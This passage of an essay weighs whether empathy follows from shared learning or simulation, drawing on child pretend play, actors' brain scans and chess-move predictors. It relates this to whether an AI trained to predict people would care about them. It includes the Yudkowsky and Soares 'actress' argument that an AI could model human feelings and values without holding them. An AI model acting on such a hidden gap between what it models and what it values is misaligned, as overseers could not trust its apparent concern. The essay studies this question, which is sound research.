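The neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that people don't feel empathy just because someone else's situation resembles their own. Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up both with a fork, but no adult likes feta because she likes tofu. She has tasted both and learned the difference. Similarly, eating tofu yourself has very different consequences for you than your friend Ahmed eating it, since only the first fills your stomach. Byrnes accepts that feelings might spill over at first, but he expects learning to remove the spillover quickly.

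A small calculation shows how both could happen. Suppose a baby's brain describes a hug by two features, that it is a hug and that it is happening to her. It predicts the reward by adding the weights of the features present. Both weights start at 0, and after each hug the brain adjusts the weights of the features present by equal amounts to reduce its error. If her own hugs bring a reward of 1, each weight ends up at 0.5.

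The first time she sees someone else get a hug, only the first feature is present, so she predicts a reward of 0.5. This is the spillover that Millidge describes. No reward comes, so her brain lowers the weight for hugs in general. After enough hugs of both kinds, that weight settles at 0 and the weight for the hug happening to her settles at 1. Her predictions are then correct in every case, and she no longer expects any reward when someone else is hugged.

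The example assumes that seeing someone else get a hug brings no reward of its own. If evolution had made it rewarding, she would go on liking it, but because of an evolved mechanism and not the overlap. The spillover could also last if her brain didn't learn from what happens to others. Byrnes himself has suggested something like this, that the brain may detect when a thought is about someone else's feelings and withhold the correction.

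Millidge concedes much of this. In the discussion under his essay, he agrees that strong enough training would probably remove the effect, and says that people do lose empathy as they see more suffering. He thinks of the spillover as a raw signal, which another part of the brain might turn into shared happiness or pleasure at the other's misfortune, depending on whether the person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes also thinks the overlap may contribute to our social instincts. They still disagree about how much the additional mechanism has to do, and neither describes it in any detail in these exchanges.

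### Kulveit's argument from simulation

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, gave a different reason to expect empathy. Like Gordon, he thinks simulating other people with one's own brain is an efficient way to predict them. Because the simulation uses some of the same machinery that handles one's own bodily sensations and goals, it also produces similar feelings.

This adds a conclusion about feelings to simulation theory. In Millidge's account, the reward model makes a mistake when it responds to someone else's hug, whereas a simulator who feels a little of her opponent's alarm may be predicting him correctly. Learning wouldn't obviously remove her feeling, because it is part of how the prediction works.

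Byrnes replies that we can use an analogy without adopting the feelings attached to it. You might work out how to pick up feta by remembering how you pick up tofu, and still dislike feta. He agrees that people simulate others' feelings by default, but he denies that this gives them a motive to help. Someone without any special mechanism might see Ahmed punched, briefly think of being punched herself, notice that nothing hurt, and carry on with her day.

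The comparison with food is less convincing here than it was against Millidge. You can remember how a fork goes into tofu without tasting it, but simulating someone's fear might require you to be slightly afraid. The naltrexone and placebo studies suggest that people's capacity to feel pain affects how unpleasant they find it to watch someone else in pain, roughly as Kulveit would predict. But people who have never felt pain can still judge it in others, so there must be another way to do it.

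Even if Kulveit is right about the feelings, caring requires more than having them. A person who feels bad because she is simulating someone in pain can help him, but she can also look away or think about something else, which is often easier. One commenter said he avoids thinking about how hamburgers are made because he expects he would lose his appetite if he had to watch.

The same simulation can also produce opposite reactions. Another commenter described slowly losing a strategy game and then suddenly turning it around. He vividly imagines his opponent's dismay and chuckles. A chess player who foresees your horror at noticing her rook understands your feelings, and may have simulated them, but she is looking forward to the moment. Her pleasure must come from something other than the feeling she simulates, such as her wish to win. A friend could simulate the same horror and want to comfort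 you, so his wish must also come from something other than the simulated feeling.

### Testing the accounts

Millidge's account predicts that people will feel more for those who resemble them. People do empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to ours. But an evolved mechanism for caring predicts much the same pattern, because evolution would favour helping relatives and allies.

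Evidence from animals has a similar weakness. Rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat receive shocks, and will give up food if pulling the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat. If empathy results from the way mammals learn, it should be widespread among them, and it seems to be. But the lever experiment is hard for Millidge to explain. A rat that goes hungry because of a mistaken prediction has a strong incentive to correct it, so if the rat keeps refusing the food, something is probably maintaining its reluctance.

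A study of teenagers who grew up amid the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fits Millidge's account better. He reports that both Jewish Israelis and Arab Palestinians responded at first to the pain of people on either side, and that the response to the other side was then suppressed. We would expect this if a broad response comes first and learning narrows it, but also if evolution supplied the broad response.

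Millidge argues that psychopathy results from a poor reward model. Psychopaths learn badly from punishment, so they may also fail to extend what they have learned from their own pain to other people's. Byrnes could say that they lack the mechanism that makes others' feelings matter to them. Meffert's results are a problem for any account in which caring follows automatically from the ability to simulate others, because the offenders seemed largely able to do so. Kulveit could answer that they seldom simulate others unless asked, but he would then have to explain why, since simulating people is supposed to be so useful for predicting them.

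Byrnes's view of caring is more convincing, mainly because the same understanding can lead to comfort, cruelty or indifference. But his view is incomplete until someone identifies the mechanism. Most adults still flinch when they see a stranger punched hard in the stomach, although they have had years to learn that watching doesn't hurt them.

Millidge is interested in this question partly because of AI. He thinks a machine with a learned reward model might come to care about people to some degree if it represented their experiences much as it represents its own. He notes that a machine in a data centre lacks a body like ours, and another commenter suspects that it would use separate circuits for itself and for us. Finding representations of emotion in a language model would not settle this, since predicting what people write requires them. Like Yudkowsky, Millidge accepts that an AI could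 understand your distress without caring about it. He proposes that developers look for any spillover in a machine and strengthen it through training. They would have to do this before further training taught the machine to tell our rewards from its own.

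## Pretend play and acting: whether a simulated mind stays contained

People's own knowledge, thirst or wishes often affect their predictions of others. Simulating another person's state can also affect the person doing the simulating. Someone who imagines being a lost hiker may become uneasy herself, and an actor who plays a jealous husband every night might become somewhat jealous at home. "Containment" means preventing states you have only simulated or pretended to have from changing your own beliefs, feelings, goals or actions.

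Yudkowsky and Soares's actress argument in If Anyone Builds It depends partly on the claim that simulations usually stay contained. Pretend play and acting are good tests of this claim because children and actors deliberately take up another outlook and later drop it.

### The tea party

Children begin to pretend in their second year, when they are still learning what things are and what they are called. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending doesn't undermine what they know. A child whose mother hands her a banana and says that the telephone is ringing could easily become confused about bananas, telephones or her mother's behavior.

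*Pretending and believing* (Leslie, 1994) describes an experiment with ten children aged 26 to 36 months. An experimenter told each child that it was a toy seal's birthday and got the child to "fill" two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Both cups were dry throughout, but all ten children pointed to the right ones. The chance of all ten doing so by guessing is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

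Later in the party, the seal turned a cup upside down over a toy pig's head, and the experimenter asked what had happened to the pig. Children said he got wet, or wiped him with a tissue. The experimenter also "undressed" a toy lamb, putting each invisible garment on the same patch of table, and bathed him in a space between four bricks. When the experimenter scooped a cup through this bath and asked what was in the cup, nine of the ten children indicated water. The experimenter then asked nine children to dress the lamb again, and all nine reached for or pointed to the bare patch of table where his clothes were supposed to be.

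Without being told, the children concluded that the upturned cup was now empty. To do so, they had to combine the pretend premise that the cup held juice with the real knowledge that liquid falls out of an upturned container. The cup really was empty, but Leslie points out that the children were still pretending, because they concluded that the juice had gone. Similarly, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described two sisters whose favourite game was pretending to be sisters.

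A child could have answered the cup question correctly by calling whichever cup the experimenter had just handled the empty one, but that wouldn't explain why she wiped the pig. The study included only ten children, though Paul Harris and a colleague repeated and extended it. They interpreted the results in line with simulation theory, which Leslie does not.

The experiment is better evidence of inference than of containment, because a child who thought the pig was really soaked would have wiped him too. The lamb's clothes are more informative, because a child who thought they were real should have been puzzled when her fingers closed on nothing, and Leslie's list of the children's responses includes no sign of puzzlement. The best evidence comes from ordinary life. Two-year-olds are constantly learning new words, but they don't come away from pretending a banana is a telephone thinking that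 "telephone" means banana. In 1986, Henry Wellman and David Estes asked three-year-olds whether things could be touched and whether other people could see them, and found that even children that young could tell real things from pretend ones.

In an earlier paper, *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003), the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler named the two sides of this ability. "Mirroring" means events in the game follow much the same rules as real ones, so an upturned cup loses its tea. "Quarantining" means pretend events have effects only within the game, so the child doesn't expect the spilled tea to make the table wet. A theory of pretending has to explain how the child can use knowledge about liquids in the game without concluding that the real table is wet.

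### Three ways to keep pretence apart from belief

Leslie explains containment by a process he calls decoupling. Normally, the thought that a cup is full leads a child to expect a drink. To pretend that it is full, she copies the thought and treats the copy as we treat quoted words, which we can report without asserting them. Leslie writes the result as *I pretend the empty cup "it is full"*. This specifies who is pretending, that the attitude is pretence, which real object the pretence is about, and what is being pretended.

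The quotation marks change which conclusions follow. "The empty cup is full" is a contradiction, but "I pretend the empty cup 'it is full'" isn't, because only the fullness is inside the quotation. If you pretend that the cup "is both empty and full", the contradiction returns, because both parts are now inside. On Leslie's account, the child's ordinary inference mechanism works separately on what is inside and what is outside. When she upturns the cup, she uses her ordinary knowledge of liquids to conclude that the table is wet, and that conclusion stays inside the quotation with the premise it came from.

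The same structure can represent beliefs, such as Maxi's belief about his chocolate, if you replace "pretends" with "believes". Leslie argues that one mechanism lets a child both pretend and understand other people's pretending, which would explain why both abilities appear at about the same age, between 18 and 24 months.

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich propose that the mind keeps pretence separate from its beliefs, in a workspace called the Possible World Box. A child who pretends that a cup contains tea puts that premise in the box. Her beliefs are available there too, except the ones she has to change to fit the premise, such as her belief that the cup is empty. She then works out what else would be true, using the same inference system that she uses on her real beliefs. Leslie's theory also reuses ordinary inference, but in Nichols and Stich's theory the results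 are contained because they stay in the box and don't count as beliefs when she decides what to do.

On this account, a child can pretend without having a concept of pretending, because she only has to behave in a way that would be appropriate if the cup contained tea. Leslie had already objected to a similar idea from Josef Perner about how children understand other people's pretence. Suppose a child sees her mother talking into a banana and takes her to be acting as if it were a telephone. There is no telephone, so the child still needs some idea of how an imaginary one could make her mother talk. Leslie thinks she can get this only by attributing an attitude to her mother. He adds that someone who mistakenly believes the banana is a telephone also acts as if it were one. If two-year-olds understand pretence only as acting-as-if, we would need a reason to think that four-year-olds understand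 false belief as anything more.

This is a good argument about understanding other people's pretence but a weaker one about the child's own, because people can do many things without having a concept of what they are doing. The disagreement continued for decades, and Stich and Tarzia returned to Leslie's theory in *The pretense debate* (2015).

Currie and Ravenscroft think that one mechanism handles both imagined and real beliefs, but that the two are different kinds of state. A child who pretends that the cup is full has a belief-like imagining, which stays contained because of how imagining differs from believing. She can imagine that the cup is full while looking at its dry bottom, and her imagining doesn't make her expect a drink. This is the closest of the three accounts to simulation theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such pretend states as "imperfect copies"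 of the genuine ones.

However, calling imagining a different kind of state describes containment without explaining what in the mind produces it. Nichols and Stich's Possible World Box has a similar weakness, because it stands for a way of treating certain thoughts, not necessarily a particular place in the brain. The tea party example doesn't show which of the three accounts is right, because in all of them the child actually reasons from premises she doesn't believe. In that limited sense, a two-year-old can already simulate another outlook without adopting it.

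### Whether pretenders have pretend desires

The accounts differ more sharply on what moves a child to act. Suppose a girl at the tea party lifts an empty cup to her lips. Nichols and Stich say she does this because she really wants to behave roughly as she would if the cup contained tea, and believes that she would then lift it and sip. Currie and Ravenscroft think she can also have a desire-like imagining, an imagined wish for tea, which works together with her imagined belief that the cup contains some.

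Nichols and Stich's view easily explains why pretending stops where it does. A child who bakes pies out of mud holds one up to her mouth but doesn't bite, because she wants to play at eating. If an imagined desire to eat were moving her, something would have to stop her at the last moment. Their view also explains how a child can pretend to be a fallen tree. A tree has no desires for her to imagine, but she can want to lie as still as one.

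Defenders of pretend desires, including the philosopher David Velleman, think this makes play too detached. A boy charging around the garden as a bear seems to be after honey, not comparing his performance with his idea of what a bear would do. But people often act on a desire without thinking about it. Someone who wants to speak French at dinner can do so without constantly reminding herself that she wants to.

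Fiction provides another argument for pretend desires. People watching *Romeo and Juliet* want Juliet to wake up in time, yet most of them would be annoyed if the actors changed the ending. This wish therefore seems unlike an ordinary desire about the performance. But it could be a real desire about what happens to her in the story, one that conflicts with another real desire to see the play Shakespeare wrote. People often have conflicting desires, so this argument isn't decisive either.

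The dispute over pretend desires affects how much a predictor has to contain. In Goldman's off-line routine, you predict that Frank will enter the café by giving your decision mechanism a pretend desire for beer. If pretend desires exist, you have a copy of Frank's desire, and something has to stop it from sending you to the bar. If they don't, you have to know that Frank wants a beer and use your own planner to work out how he could get one, which leaves no copied desire to contain.

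A real desire to play explains children's games more simply than pretend desires do, since everyone agrees that children want to play. But adults might still use pretend desires when they predict someone's decision.

### Monsters, poison and glass floors

Children's pretending sometimes affects them after the game. In 1991, Paul Harris and colleagues asked children to pretend there was a monster in a box, and afterwards the children were apprehensive about what was inside. Wellman and Estes had found that children clearly understood the difference between real and pretend, but Harris and colleagues suggested that this was because they had asked about ordinary things like pretend cookies and cups.

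In *The Influences of the Situational Actuality, Recognition of Real Existence, and Evocation*, Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues (2003) used a version of this task. They showed children two empty boxes, asked them to imagine a monster in one, and asked whether the monster was real. The second box is useful because a child who is merely nervous in a strange room should be equally wary of both.

A child who avoids a box after pretending that it holds a monster may be frightened without believing that anything is inside. She may also have begun to wonder whether something is, since many young children aren't sure that monsters don't exist, and an adult who mentions one might seem to know something. Or she may still be playing. A feeling, a belief or nothing at all may have carried over from the game, and we can't tell which from her wariness alone.

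Adults can also be wary of things they know are harmless. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people were reluctant to eat sugar from a bottle labeled as poison, even though they knew the label was false. Gendler (2008) reports that, over several decades, Rozin found many well-educated Western adults acting as if they accepted laws of magic, such as the law that brief contact between two things can permanently transfer properties from one to the other.

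Reluctance is a modest effect. Someone who can easily get sugar elsewhere loses nothing by avoiding the bottle, so slight unease is enough to put her off. If she believed the bottle contained poison, she would presumably also warn other people.

Gendler explains such cases by distinguishing belief from "alief", an automatic response that combines a way of seeing the situation with a feeling and an urge to act. Her main example is a glass walkway high above a canyon. People who step onto it believe it will hold them, or they would stay off it. But they also have an alief, which Gendler puts into words as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!" In the same way, someone can believe that a bottle contains sugar and have an alief about poison.

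The distinction explains how people can know they are safe and still tremble. But neither the walkway nor the label involves simulating anyone. People on the walkway can see the drop, and nobody asked Rozin's participants to imagine that the sugar was poison. These cases show that people's feelings and actions can conflict with their beliefs, which would make it easier for a simulated state to influence the simulator's own feelings and actions. The monster in the box is more direct evidence that this happens, because there the fear began with pretending.

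In *Imaginative contagion*, Gendler collected other cases in which imagining something has effects we would expect only from perceiving or believing it. The cases include mental pictures, imagined movements, emotions about fiction, and social priming, in which thinking about a kind of person is supposed to make people act more like them. The priming cases would be the most relevant here, since they come closest to taking on another person's character, but they are also the least secure, because researchers have failed to reproduce several of the best-known results. A reply to Gendler, *Belief and pretense* (2006), considers whether contagion should change our account of how people form beliefs, since imagining sometimes seems to produce beliefs or something like them.

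### Actors in role

Actors offer a harder test than children at a tea party, because they may spend hours trying to play another person convincingly. Many actors in North America train in a method derived from the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski, in which they study a character's history and motives and then try to live through the scene as if it were happening to them.

Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 actors with this kind of training. The actors were 21 on average, eleven were women, and all but one were third- or fourth-year theatre students. They silently answered questions such as whether they would go to a party they were not invited to. In one scan they answered as themselves, in another for someone they knew well, and in a third as themselves but in a British accent. In the fourth, the men answered as Romeo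 and the women as Juliet, at the time of the balcony scene.

Before the acting scan, the actors could take as long as they needed to get into character, and they took 67 seconds on average. Afterwards, they rated how much they had felt in character at an average of 7.5 out of 10.

When the actors answered as Romeo or Juliet, parts of the front of the brain near the midline were less active than when they answered as themselves. Other studies have linked these areas to thinking about oneself, so Brown and colleagues suggest that acting may involve a "loss of self". The precuneus, an area further back, was more active during acting than in any other condition. Brown and colleagues connect this with an old idea in acting theory that actors have a split consciousness, in which they are themselves and someone else at once.

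These two suggestions have different implications for containment. An actor who lost himself in Romeo would have no self left to keep Romeo contained, whereas one with a split consciousness would still be aware enough to remember his lines and avoid hurting the actor who plays Tybalt. The scans don't establish either suggestion, because the precuneus also takes part in attention and mental imagery, and the areas that became less active do more than represent the self.

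The result for the British accent makes the "loss of self" interpretation harder to accept. The experimenters told the actors to remain themselves and give their usual answers, yet speaking in the accent reduced activity in much the same areas as acting did, though less strongly. Brown and colleagues think that changing how someone speaks can already move her away from herself. But the activity might also fall whenever people answer in an unfamiliar way. One of the areas is normally more active at rest than during a task, so extra effort could be enough to reduce its activity.

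Brown and colleagues also point out that the actors already knew how they and their friends would answer, but had to invent answers for Romeo and Juliet. Each scan contained only nine questions, and because the actors answered silently, nobody could check how well they stayed in character. The analysis began with a lenient statistical threshold but then corrected for the number of comparisons. Because of an earlier study of people without acting training, Brown and colleagues expected activity in one midline area to fall less during acting than when answering for someone else, but it fell more.

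Greaves, Pinti and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Theater Neuroscience*, had six professional actors from a London company wear portable brain sensors while rehearsing scenes from *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. A voice occasionally called the actors' own names or their partners'. Hearing their own names produced a response at the front of the brain that was weaker when they were acting than when they were walking around or reading a prologue aloud.

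We would expect this result if an actor playing Titania thinks of herself less as Nica, but also if she is simply too busy to notice her name. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that the demands of acting might mask the response, and walking and reading from a page are both much less demanding than playing a scene from memory. They also treated 19 recordings from six people as a sample of 19, although recordings from the same person are likely to be similar. Greaves (2026), reviewing the field in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, takes both studies as evidence that playing a character can suppress the self, and reports that a replication of the *Romeo and Juliet* study is under way.

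Both experiments measured actors during a performance, whereas any carryover from the role would show up afterwards. Researchers could test for it by measuring actors' own attitudes and moods before and after a long run of a play, and comparing actors in very different roles. An actor who plays Iago for six months might become more suspicious of his friends than the actor who plays Cassio. If both changed equally, the likelier cause would be something they shared, such as working late nights.

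### Which states escape

The human evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares best when the simulated state is a belief about something easy to check. A two-year-old can work out that a pretend cup has spilled and still know that the table is dry, perhaps partly because she can look at the table. Imagining a monster in a closed box, which children couldn't see into, seemed to make them less sure about what was inside.

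Feelings appear to escape more often than beliefs. Children became apprehensive after imagining a monster, and people can find it unpleasant to watch someone else in pain. No study has compared how often different kinds of state escape, so this ranking rests on cases that researchers collected because they were striking. One plausible explanation is that the systems that produce fear and disgust respond to what a thought is about, whether or not the person believes it. On Nichols and Stich's theory, a thought in the Possible World Box can have the same content as a belief, so these systems would respond to pretence too.

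Yudkowsky and Soares accept something like this for people. They say that a person predicts how an angry friend will act by letting some part of herself be angry and seeing what she would then do. In that case the feeling is real and can affect her, but she contains it, and remains herself, by keeping it weak, brief and away from her decisions.

We have the least evidence about whether a character's goals carry over to the actor. Actors who play murderers don't usually commit murder, but smaller changes in what actors want would be much harder to notice. If Nichols and Stich are right about pretend desires, a role may not give the actor any new desires that could carry over.

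Children and actors also have their own beliefs and wants to go back to when the game or play is over. The young actors who played Romeo and Juliet had about 21 years of life as themselves before they spent a few hours in character. Their example is therefore a poor guide to a network that learned every outlook it has by predicting other people.

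## Whether an accurate predictor must work out the decision

The waiter who predicts Frank's orders needs just ten numbers on his card, because the orders depend only on the price. Most decisions depend on more than one thing. Suppose a bank clerk decides whether to lend by looking at 10 yes-or-no answers on a form. Each extra question doubles the number of ways to fill in the form, so a table of her decisions needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, which a colleague could write out. With 30 questions, it needs about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) rows. A colleague who had seen her decisions on a million different forms would know less than a thousandth of the table.

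To predict the clerk's decision on a new form, he has to find a pattern in her decisions on the old ones. There must be one, because she hasn't memorized a table with a billion rows either. She uses some procedure that fits in a brain, so a predictor that followed the same procedure would be compact too. But the argument from size doesn't show that a compact predictor has to follow her procedure.

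Suppose she starts from zero, adds a point for each yes, subtracts one for each no, and lends if the total ends up above zero. Her colleague could do the same, or he could count yeses and noes and stop reading once he has seen 16 yeses or 15 noes, since the remaining answers can't change the result. The second method always gives her answer, usually sooner, without computing her running total.

Or he could use a rule that is only nearly right. Suppose the clerk also refuses anyone whose last ten answers are all no. This changes her decision only if at least 16 of the applicant's first 20 answers are yes. If yes and no are equally likely for every question, the extra rule changes the decision about six times in a million. A colleague who hadn't noticed it would predict almost every decision correctly, but would be wrong about every applicant whose result it changed.

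The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a look-up table, in his 1981 article "Psychologism and Behaviorism". His imaginary machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Nobody could build it, because the table would be too large. If the other speaker had 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a table for ten turns would need 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ entries. Tables do work for smaller problems, and chess programs use complete ones for endings with only a few pieces left.

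Block's machine shows that a predictor can in principle give all the right answers without working anything out at the time. But the answers have to come from somewhere. In Block's story, the machine can avoid the work of deciding only because programmers have already thought of the sensible replies for every conversation that might take place.

### When predicting is harder than acting

A compact predictor may need more intelligence than the person it predicts, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Someone can write such a line by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A language model reads from left to right, so it gets 8,633 first and has to find the primes.

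Suppose the writer picks at random from the 21 two-digit primes. A model that ignores the product can only give each prime a probability of 1/21, so its penalty on the first prime is about 3.0. A model that can factor 8,633 can narrow the first prime to 89 or 97, which reduces the penalty to 0.69.

The writer only had to multiply, so a model that factors 8,633 isn't repeating what the writer did. The model could instead multiply the 231 possible pairs one at a time until it got 8,633. That would amount to running the writer many times, much as inverse planning runs a planner for goals the agent may not have. With primes hundreds of digits long, there are far too many pairs to try, and nobody knows a factoring method fast enough on an ordinary computer.

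Yudkowsky thinks that much ordinary text is hard to predict for similar reasons. People make mistakes without effort, but a predictor has to work out which mistakes they will make. An actress who played you perfectly, errors included, wouldn't have to be as error-prone as you. Authors may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token. Anyone can make up a phrase like "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but a mind would have to know the speaker extraordinarily well to give "mongo" a 20% chance in advance. He concludes that predicting all this text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as humans do.

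Commenters disagreed about whether this follows. One noted that the difficulty of a prediction task depends on how accurate the predictions must be. Predicting what your own retina will register, well enough to live a normal life, is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly. Others defended the essay's narrower point that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, and even critics of the argument accepted this.

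Training can only reward accuracy that the network can reach. If no small adjustment brings a network closer to factoring a 600-digit number, it will learn to spread its probability over the possible digits, which still incurs a penalty. A network also can't simulate an author's whole afternoon of drafting in the computation steps it has for one token, so it must use a shorter method or make mistakes.

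Yudkowsky's examples therefore show that an ideal predictor would do things that no author does. We learn less from them about a real predictor, which might use a human method wherever that was easiest to learn. Researchers can test this in chess by comparing a predictor's accuracy with and without a procedure that people use.

### Predicting chess moves with and without search

Chess websites record every move in millions of games, along with each player's rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Strong players are thought to look ahead at possible moves and replies, which programmers call "search".

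In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tried to predict people's moves with ordinary chess engines, which search for the best move. Limiting how far ahead the engine Stockfish searched made it play worse, but no more like a human. Its stronger versions predicted players' moves better at almost every level, including weak ones. They then trained nine versions of a network called Maia on human games, each for a different rating band from 1100 to 1900, and used them to predict the most likely move without search. Maia predicted people's moves much better than the engines did, and each version did best on players near its own level.

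Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to Maia but kept it close to human play. Their program tries out one line of play after another. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = v + c × h × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here v is how well the move has turned out so far, h is the probability Maia gives it, N is the number of lines tried from this position, and n is the number of those lines that began with this move. The constant c controls how strongly the search favours moves people would play.

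Suppose Maia gives a capture a probability of 0.9 and a retreat 0.1. The program has tried 12 lines starting with the capture, with an average value of 0.5, and 4 starting with the retreat, with an average value of 0.7. If c is 2, the capture scores 1.05 and the retreat 0.86, so the program tries the capture again. If c is 0.5, the capture scores 0.64 and the retreat 0.74, so it tries the retreat. After 50 lines, it predicts the move it has tried most often.

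The table shows how often each method predicted the move that the player made.

| Players' rating | Maia alone | With search, best value of c | With search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search helped more with stronger players, and Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players plan more deeply. But the gains are small, and picking the best of five values of c makes them look slightly larger, which matters most for the 0.2-point gain at 1100. Finding a good move is a different task from predicting the move a particular kind of player will choose. When c was 0.5, the search strayed further from human play and predicted worse than Maia alone at every level.

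Later networks have done better than this without search. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which learns from written game records much as a language model learns from text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier predictors on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Predictor | Search | Moves predicted |
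|---|---|---|
| Maia | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

Search added only 0.2 points to Allie's accuracy, and Maia-3 beat both versions of Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters (adjustable numbers). GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed to play chess, did better than Maia. Part of the difference arises because Allie and Maia-3 get information about how the game reached the current position, whereas Maia-2 gets only the position itself.

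For weak and middling players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players are too inconsistent for any method to predict them much better. But some apparent inconsistency may come from circumstances the predictor doesn't know about. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) found that giving a small network the last 20 moves as well as the position made it 5.24 percentage points more accurate, and adding the clock improved accuracy by another 2.38 points. The network reached 55.23% overall, but on slower games, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

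Search seems to matter much more for predicting the very best players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, combined a smaller version of Maia-3 with Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 likeliest moves. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in fast games by players rated above 3000. The gains between 2500 and 2800 were tiny, but they are weak evidence about search, because in that range Stockfish analysed only the slower games, a small minority.

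Undetected cheating might explain the result for the best players, since anyone who secretly consulted an engine would be easier to predict with an engine. Accounts that belonged to chess programs or had broken the site's rules supplied at least three quarters of the data above 3000 before Carlson removed them. The remaining sample included only 105 players.

Even if the players were all honest, Stockfish doesn't reach its evaluations as they do, because it examines far more positions than a person can in a few seconds. It is also unclear how much people search in a fast game. Carlson recalls the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and later work that attributed the masters' skill to seeing which moves are worth considering. If a player recognises the position and moves at once, a network that picks a move without searching is closer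 to running her decision than one that searches.

A network without a search procedure might also look ahead internally. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and others that found evidence of learned planning inside a chess network. We therefore can't infer from the accuracy comparisons how Maia-3 arrives at a move.

### What a network represents when it predicts a mistake

Maia-2 takes the player's rating as an input, so the same network can predict both a beginner's move and an expert's in the same position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this to study what happens inside the network when it predicts a blunder. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicted a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

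They first trained simple formulas to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a certain piece was under threat, from the network's internal state. The formulas were right about 96% of the time, with almost no difference between ratings. Then they retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, to give the best move at every rating. In the lowest band of ratings, the network's accuracy at finding the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on internal states from the highest rating, accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%.

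So Maia-2 seems to represent the threat even when it predicts that a beginner will ignore it. This fits Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress. It is also evidence against the idea that a network predicts a beginner by losing the knowledge that the beginner lacks.

But a beginner might notice that her knight is under attack and still choose a bad move, and then she and the network would be more alike than they seem. Training also gave the retrained layers information about what sort of problem to solve, because each dealt with positions involving one kind of fact. On other kinds of position, the layers mostly did worse than the original. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way.

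Maia-3's computation does change with the rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off small parts of the network one at a time and measured how much a move's score changed. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the parts that mattered most were deeper in the network. For moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network.

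This might mean that the network does more processing to predict a stronger player. It is weaker evidence that the network looks further ahead, because the shift was no larger for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one. Smaller shifts also occurred for quiet moves and even blunders.

### Centaur

Chess is only one kind of decision. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to use a single model to predict what people do in many different psychology experiments. Their data set, Psych-101, describes 160 experiments in words and records more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They used it to tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

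Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted people outside its training data more accurately than existing models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also worked on familiar tasks with new stories or altered structures, and on some entirely new kinds of task. They presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur predicts people's choices well, but raises theoretical concerns about inferring that it shares the mechanisms behind them. A predictor can match people's choices without sharing those mechanisms. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and pick the same one as last time in 80% of rounds. A rule that gives "same again" a probability of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss (lower is better). The rule doesn't use either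 machine's payouts, although the players may be thinking mostly about them.

Centaur's success on new tasks is better evidence that it works out decisions than its success with new people, since it can't have memorised the answers to a task it wasn't trained on. But some shortcuts work on new tasks too. For example, people repeat their earlier choices in many kinds of experiment, so a model could predict some choices by copying previous ones.

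Centaur also receives the earlier rounds as text, whereas a participant has to remember them. It could match her choices by learning to give old results less weight, without forgetting anything. Its general record of predicting choices can't rule this out, so researchers would need a separate test, such as a memory task that requires people to hold more numbers in mind than they can. If Centaur had something like human memory, it should start to fail at about the same point as people do, even without training data from such tasks.

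### When accuracy forces the calculation

If the bank clerk's colleague wants to predict her decision correctly on every form, he will sometimes have to read all 30 answers. When the first 29 include 15 yeses and 14 noes, the last answer determines her decision, so a method that ignores it can't always be right. He must therefore take account of anything that could change her decision, but he doesn't have to combine the answers as she does. If he can tolerate a few mistakes, he can also ignore some of the answers.

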